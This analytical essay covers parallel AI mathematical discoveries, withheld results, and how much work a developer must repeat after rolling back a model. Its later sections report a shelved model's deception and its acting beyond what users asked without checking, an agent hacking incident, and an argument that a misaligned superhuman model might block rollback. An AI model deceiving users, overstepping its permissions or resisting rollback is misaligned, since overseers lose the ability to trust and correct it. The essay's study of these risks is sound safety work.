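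The two sides also quarrelled over credit. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Bubeck replied that he never asked for this on the pair's own paper and objected only to an Anthropic employee becoming an author of OpenAI's proof. He apologised for a remark about Buckmaster's career. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair were first to the Euler result with a smooth force.

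### Two laboratories, one day

On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis says that the steps any method needs on the hardest lists must also grow exponentially with n, to at least about 2^(cn) for some fixed number c greater than zero.

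Both models found a method that takes

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The O allows for a constant multiplier. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn however small c is. It shrinks very slowly. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's method beats trying every setting only when there are more than 10^10000 switches.

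Neither announcement could have prompted the other company's discovery, because both models had found their methods on October 16, ten days earlier. OpenAI then spent ten days rewriting its unreadable first version and dated its manuscript October 25. News of a rival's proof could at most have affected when each company published.

Independent discovery is the best explanation so far, although it is a striking coincidence that both companies found the result on the same day. If each had been equally likely to succeed on any day in a month, the chance of a match would be about 1 in 30. A private rumour or a new paper that both models read could explain the timing, but no evidence of either has emerged. The identical time bound doesn't prove copying, since two strong models that have read the same literature may well arrive at the same bound.

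Four weeks later, on November 23, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own within hours, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem dates from the late 1970s and compares two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. VP ≠ VNP means that they can't do the same for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

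Anthropic's release probably did not prompt OpenAI's discovery. OpenAI would have had to find a proof, write it up and check it in Lean within hours, whereas the same steps took 105 hours for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI more likely already had the proof and hurried to publish it. This argument assumes that no word had leaked in the days before the release, but word leaked easily in September.

Earlier successes may have helped both companies more generally. After Navier–Stokes, they knew that a model could settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so each had good reason to try its best model on every other famous problem. Two laboratories with similar models and the same list of targets will sometimes succeed at about the same time, even if neither hears about the other's progress.

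In an earlier case, the news clearly came first. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's staff then gave the problem to isolated copies of Claude Mythos, which also solved it, often by a different route. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic called this a sign of "serious overhang", presumably meaning that models could already solve problems that nobody had thought to give them. If the copies received only the problem, the news helped Anthropic's staff choose it but did not help Mythos solve it.

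Knowing the outcome can narrow the search considerably. Most mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. Someone who was 90% sure of this gains log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, of information on learning that it is false. They also know to stop looking for a proof and start looking for a better arrangement.

### Why a rumour is worth so much in mathematics

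A researcher can easily check a finished proof with Lean, which confirms that each step follows and that the argument ends at the theorem written in the file. A person still has to confirm that this is the theorem they meant, but they can do so by reading a short statement rather than a hundred pages of argument. Anthropic kept its statement of the Exponential Time result short for this reason. The agents that tried to reinvent a training method could mistake a lucky run for progress or a bug for a failed idea. A complete Lean proof rules out the first mistake, and error messages often show where to look for a bug. Lean is much less help in judging a promising idea that nobody has yet turned into a proof.

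A company can also buy more attempts almost immediately. Across all the problems, OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes. Willison (2026) calculated that these would cost about $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, consistent with Bubeck's estimate of several million. Anthropic's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with 14 million tokens, which would cost $700 at the same price, excluding any failed attempts and the cost of developing the model.

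OpenAI had agents working within about a day of hearing the rumour, whereas Stalin could increase the bomb project's budget overnight but his scientists still had to find uranium and build reactors. OpenAI also didn't have to wait for someone with the right training, as GCHQ did between Ellis's proof and Cocks's method. Bubeck says nobody on OpenAI's team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. METR quotes Anthropic's description of another case, in which a staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model.

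Experiments on puzzles suggest that people persist longer when they think a solution is likely, but AI agents can continue for as long as somebody pays for them. In mathematics, news of a rival's success therefore matters mostly to whoever controls the computing budget, and a credible rumour can quickly change how much they spend on AI. METR suggested in August 2026 that differences in such spending might partly explain why discovery was accelerating more in some fields than in others.

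Acting on a false rumour is fairly cheap for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI spent about 170 billion tokens, or $8.5 million at the public price, on problems other than Navier–Stokes. It can afford that for a chance at several famous problems, but a university department probably could not, and might need much stronger evidence before it started.

### What outsiders can learn from a withheld result

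On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They informed the US government before the public, and have not revealed which algorithms are affected or how the attacks work. They said the public faced no immediate threat.

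They had to disclose something, because people won't replace their encryption without a reason. But an attacker can learn from the announcement that the weaknesses exist and lie in the mathematics rather than in careless programming. Because two companies found weaknesses separately, success probably doesn't depend on a trick known to only one of them, and another model of similar ability might find the weaknesses too.

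The statement also narrows the list of targets. The companies said that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected, and that they would finish their own move to those standards in the first half of 2027. Those standards mainly replace the methods that computers use to agree on keys and sign messages, so an attacker would probably start with the older methods. According to Bloomingbit (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used later version of the scheme that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published. An attacker who had been considering eight algorithms and could now exclude five would have less than half of the search left.

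Cryptography also has the features that made the Navier–Stokes rumour so useful. Attackers can easily test a method on keys they have made themselves, and they can pay for more attempts. Most attackers do not yet have a model as capable as the ones that made these discoveries. The announcement gives defenders a head start until such models become available, and its value depends on how many defenders replace their encryption by then.

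Anthropic withheld a different kind of information in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers.

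A competitor reading the published version learns that the speed-up is achievable, roughly how large it is, and its likely cause, but not how Anthropic organised the work. This would matter most to a company that doubted whether AI agents were worth the computing power they use. OpenAI, which had announced its own automated research intern in September, would have learned much less.

The redactions are also a clue, much as the missing physics papers were for Flerov in 1942. If Anthropic's advantage came only from more chips, publishing the evidence would not help a competitor much. Its reason for withholding the evidence suggests that at least part of the advantage comes from methods that others could copy. Anthropic may have been overcautious, and competitors can't tell which methods those are, but they now have a reason to look for them.

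## What an automated research run leaves behind after a rollback

Competitors who read METR's report on Anthropic had to guess what the company had removed. A developer that rolls back its own model knows far more, and how much work it would have to repeat depends on what the run produced besides the weights.

An automated research run creates value in four ways. Agents search for an approach that works, and most of what they try fails. They then develop the successful approach until it works reliably at full scale. A final training run produces the new model's weights. The new model may also be a better researcher than the old one, so later projects need fewer resources.

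As an illustration, suppose a run used 100 units of computing: 60 on searching through approaches that failed, 15 on developing the one that worked and 25 on final training. The developer then deletes the new weights and returns to the earlier checkpoint. The table shows how much computing it would take to train an equivalent model again.

| What the developer still has | Search | Development | Final training | Total |
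|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Direction knowledge | 0 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Existence knowledge | 60 | 15 | 25 | 100 |

As in the search model, knowing that the capability is achievable doesn't shorten the search. The total of 100 is only a rough guess. A second search could be shorter than the first, but it will probably be somewhat longer, because successful runs tend to be lucky.

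A record of which approaches failed can be almost as useful as knowing which one worked. If the agents had ten approaches to try and their logs show that nine failed, a reader can work out which one succeeded.

### What companies spend on final training

In the example, final training uses a quarter of the computing. The share seems to be smaller at real companies. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated it in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* for OpenAI and for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, that disclosed their spending when they went public.

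| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share spent on final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These estimates are better supported than the split for GPT-3, where Cottier had to assume the ratio. If final training took 10 of the 100 units and the other 90 kept the same proportions, failures would take 72 and development 18. A repeat would then take 10 units with the recipe, 28 with direction knowledge and 100 with existence knowledge alone. The smaller the share of final training, the more a surviving recipe saves and the less a rollback achieves.

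But companies spent some of the rest on generating training data, basic research and models they never released, as well as on searching. A developer that had deleted its generated data would have to pay to generate it again. The shares in the table are therefore closer to the minimum cost of a repeat than to a typical one.

OpenAI's figure also depends on some guesswork. Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. These listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, so it doubled the research cost to $2 billion. OpenAI's share would be about 12% if the cost covered one year and 8% if it covered three. The figure also dates from 2024, and the split may have changed since then. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned spending on computing in 2026 at about $50 billion,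 roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Denain and Wu also used the shares to look for signs that followers save on experiments. A company behind the leaders can read their papers, train on their models' outputs, or simply learn that something is possible and concentrate on it. It should then need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final training. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, though this is probably too low. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and three companies are too few to show how much followers save.

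### When the withdrawn model did the research

If the withdrawn model made the discovery, a weaker one has to repeat it. Suppose the restored model in the example needs twice as much computing to develop the winning approach. Development then takes 30 units instead of 15, and a repeat with direction knowledge takes 55 instead of 40. A repeat with a complete recipe still takes about 25, because nobody has to discover anything. If the search also takes twice as much computing, a repeat with existence knowledge alone takes 120 + 30 + 25 = 175 units, far more than the original run.

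This problem arises only if the developer rolls back far enough. Suppose model A's agents did the research that produced model B, and B's agents did the research that produced model C. If the developer withdraws C and restores B, it still has the model that worked out how to build C. If it then learns that B was also unsafe and goes back to A, it loses that model.

The developer could get from A to C in two ways. With knowledge of C's direction, A can develop C's method itself in 55 units, or the developer can rebuild B from its recipe in 25 units and have B develop the method in 40, for a total of 65. If nobody knows C's direction, rebuilding B first takes fewer units, 125 instead of 175. B's recipe is therefore also useful to anyone who wants C, and a developer that wants to keep C out of reach has to consider both routes.

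METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measures how much an older model slows research. METR randomly assigned people to work with Fable 5 or with the older Opus 4.6, the model that had done Anthropic's weak-to-strong research. Each person had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. If the same factor applied to the computing in the example, the 55 units would become 52.

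METR's result may well not apply to automated research runs. METR measured people's time rather than computing, and its pilot had only one task, on which progress is easy to measure. The participants also had their own ideas, which they would keep after a rollback, so agents that work alone might lose more.

METR's assessment of Anthropic allows a similar estimate for a whole company. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Without that help, the pace would be about 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2 times the old one, and the same progress would take about 1.6 times as long. The 1.9 figure is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies'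 models. Most rollbacks would remove only the latest improvement in AI help, so they would slow progress less than this estimate suggests.

### How much of the work people still know

How much staff can remember after a rollback depends on how much of the research they did themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. OpenAI updated these measurements in November, and the October figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Running time is a weak measure of how useful the agents' work was.

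Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The agents' abilities were also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

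People still make most of the important choices. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and staff set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's researchers complained in November about their agents' research judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they updated METR's measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. When the models were given the task of designing new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

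If people choose the direction and agents write the code, then after a rollback that also destroys the records, people still know which direction to pursue but no longer have the recipe. In the example, a repeat would then take only 40 units instead of 25, or 55 with a weaker model.

This division of labour is already changing. OpenAI interviewed some of its researchers, who credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They evidently knew what those insights were, so they could presumably reuse them without Codex. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

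### Logs that nobody has read

Staff who understood a result can repeat it even after losing most of the records, because they can rewrite the code and recognise when something has gone wrong. Many automated runs may instead leave complete logs that nobody has read. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents record so much of their work that it can be easier to audit than a person's. It also warns that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose their detailed understanding of the systems, and that the results may be harder to follow.

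The logs can also be far too long to read. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) imagines 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second, or nearly a trillion a day in total. A thousand people reading full-time would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. On a smaller scale, OpenAI's agents have already written 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. At three quarters of a word per token, one full-time reader would need about 3,000 years to read them.

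Another model could read them much faster. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, so reading 130 billion tokens would cost about $1 million. After a rollback, though, an older model would have to read them, and it might fail to identify which of thousands of experiments had mattered.

If the winning code is intact, the developer may not need to understand it. Running it again takes about 25 units, the same as for a team that understands everything. The developer does need to understand the code when it no longer fits, for example because the developer has changed its software or wants to start from a different checkpoint. Some code will also call the withdrawn model, perhaps to write or grade training examples, and will not run properly until somebody works out what the model did there.

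If only the scores survive, the developer knows that the capability is achievable but would need about 100 units of effort to rediscover it. It could spend that effort trying to reproduce a score that was due to luck, like those in the InnovationEval experiment.

### Deleting or sealing the records

A developer that wants a rollback to last might delete the records along with the weights. How much this achieves depends on what the staff know. If they understood the approach that worked, they would only have to redo the development work. If nobody had read the logs, a repeat could take 100 units after the deletion instead of 25.

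Deleting a run's records delays rediscovery most when nobody understands the run, but those records are then also the only evidence of what went wrong. If a run produces a model that deceives its users, investigators will want to know which change made it deceptive and whether earlier checkpoints, including the restored one, have the same fault. They can't learn either from a list of scores. Without the records, the developer might also rediscover the same method a year later and not recognise it.

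Investigators already use records of this kind. After a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. To study their reasoning, it almost certainly needed some record of what they wrote at the time.

Sealing the records preserves this evidence. The developer could encrypt them, give the key to an outside body and allow access only for investigations. It could also leave transcripts of the model's harmful behaviour open to safety researchers and seal only the code, settings and training data. These are hard to separate in an automated run, because the agents' written reasoning often explains both why they misbehaved and how they improved the model. To be useful, the seal would also have to cover failed experiments, which can reveal by elimination what worked.

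Anthropic's redactions suggest some of the drawbacks of sealing an archive. METR saw evidence that the public did not, and was allowed to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's own findings depended on it. But METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A sealed archive has very few readers, and more readers might have helped to choose between those interpretations.

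Sealing is still the better choice in most cases, because a developer can delete a sealed archive later but can't restore a deleted one. The exception would be a recipe so dangerous that its theft would be worse than never understanding the accident. A seal wouldn't have stopped Fuchs, who had access to everything he passed on. It also doesn't affect what the staff remember, which they can take to another company.

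### Limits on computing and bans on research

A limit on computing slows a repeat even if everybody remembers the recipe, because someone still has to carry out the final training run. If a regulator allowed the developer in the example 5 units of computing a month, a repeat would take 5 months with the recipe, 8 with direction knowledge and 20 with existence knowledge alone. The limit and the loss of records reinforce each other, because losing knowledge adds more time when computing is scarce.

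A regulator that based its limit on the original run would set it too high. A limit of 50 units would prevent anyone from repeating the whole 100-unit project, but a developer with the recipe could still do the final training twice. Better methods can also shrink the final run, as DeepMind's revised scaling laws did for GPT-3.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows how researchers can shift to other work when a restriction is narrow. After preliminary signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company required its staff to run the model in more secure research environments. In the following week, chip use for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and chip use for other models rose by 17%. This made up for about 85% of the fall, which implies that total use dropped by only about 2%.

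If a developer restricts only its most capable models, its staff can still search for a withdrawn method on weaker ones while they wait for the restriction to end. How much they learn depends on the method. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning failed on its early small models, so a similar limit might have kept its researchers from discovering that the approach was promising. Many other methods work on small models, and for those the limit would delay only the final step of applying them to large ones.

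A government or a company could also ban the line of research, but it would have to describe what it is banning, and a precise description gives direction knowledge to everyone who reads it. A vague description might reveal less to outsiders, but it would also cover harmless research and leave staff unsure what they may do. An internal ban reveals less because most of the people it binds already know the direction.

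A developer can't write a precise ban on a method that nobody understands. If only the scores survive, the developer can ban a result, such as any model that scores above some level on a hacking test, but not the method that produced it. The developer would then discover a violation only after somebody had trained the model. This is another reason to study the logs before sealing them.

### Knowledge of the danger survives too

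People who remember what a withdrawn model could do also remember why they withdrew it, so they know to look for a fault that they may have had no test for, or no reason to expect, before the rollback. Managers who learn that a danger is real may also be more willing to pay for safety work, much as Stalin was more willing to pay for a bomb after Hiroshima. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, expanded its monitoring and raised its safety standards.

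Quick rediscovery isn't always a failure. A developer that withdraws a capable model because it deceives people may want the capability back without the deception. The surviving recipe saves computing power that the developer can spend on fixing the fault, and a rollback of a few months could be long enough to fix it.

Knowledge that a capability is achievable spreads more easily than knowledge that it is dangerous. A benchmark score can convince a rival that the capability is achievable, but the rival may suspect that the danger is exaggerated or believe that its own methods are safer. Inside the company, a new manager may also give more weight to the remembered score than to the fault, particularly if the developer has deleted the transcripts. Keeping records of the harmful behaviour is the best way to make knowledge of the danger last as long as knowledge of the capability.

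Repeating the mistake could also become more harmful with each attempt. Lermen notes that developers currently expect to be able to go back to an earlier model if something goes wrong, but argues that a strongly superhuman model with the wrong aims might prevent them. A team that rebuilds a capability without learning why the last version failed is relying on being able to roll back again.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the fifty days that followed

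On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described what the company considered high levels of deception by the model. The model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, writes that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help.

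OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, fifty days after that confirmation. The company had cancelled a release, which is not quite a rollback. Customers kept GPT-6 Astra, and cancelling a launch doesn't require anyone to delete weights, so the fifty days shouldn't be read as the time OpenAI needed to recover what it had given up.

The meaning of the fifty days depends on how GPT-6.2 Astra is related to GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra further to make it honest and released the result as GPT-6.2 Astra, the fifty days are the time it took to repair a model, not to rediscover a capability. If OpenAI went back to GPT-6 Astra and repeated most of the work with different rewards, they are an upper limit on how long replication takes a team that has the recipe. If GPT-6.2 Astra was a separate project that had begun before September 28, they provide almost no evidence about how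 long rediscovery takes.

The remark about Codex and pretraining makes it less likely that OpenAI did all the work in those fifty days. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days to train. OpenAI has much more computing power now, but if GPT-6.2 Astra had its own pretraining run, the company probably started it before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Alternatively, the two models might share a pretrained base, in which case the insights could date from well before either of them.

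The release figures also don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra can do everything that GPT-6.1 Astra could. Rojas reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. But GPT-6 Astra was the last model OpenAI had released, and a model could beat it by that much and still fall short of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved.

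OpenAI does seem to have kept its knowledge of the danger. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the new models, has a section on what the company calls "blocker deception". OpenAI may have planned that section before September, so the shelved model may not have prompted it.

GPT-6.1 Astra may even have helped to build its successor. OpenAI's researchers use agents every day, and they can use a model internally even if it is unfit for release, although Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe there too. If GPT-6.1 Astra did some of the research, OpenAI still had its best model for research, and the interval would underestimate how long rediscovery takes after a real rollback. To learn anything about rediscovery from these dates, an outsider would need to know which checkpoint GPT-6.2 Astra started from, when work on it began, which models did the research,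 and how GPT-6.1 Astra scored on the same tests.
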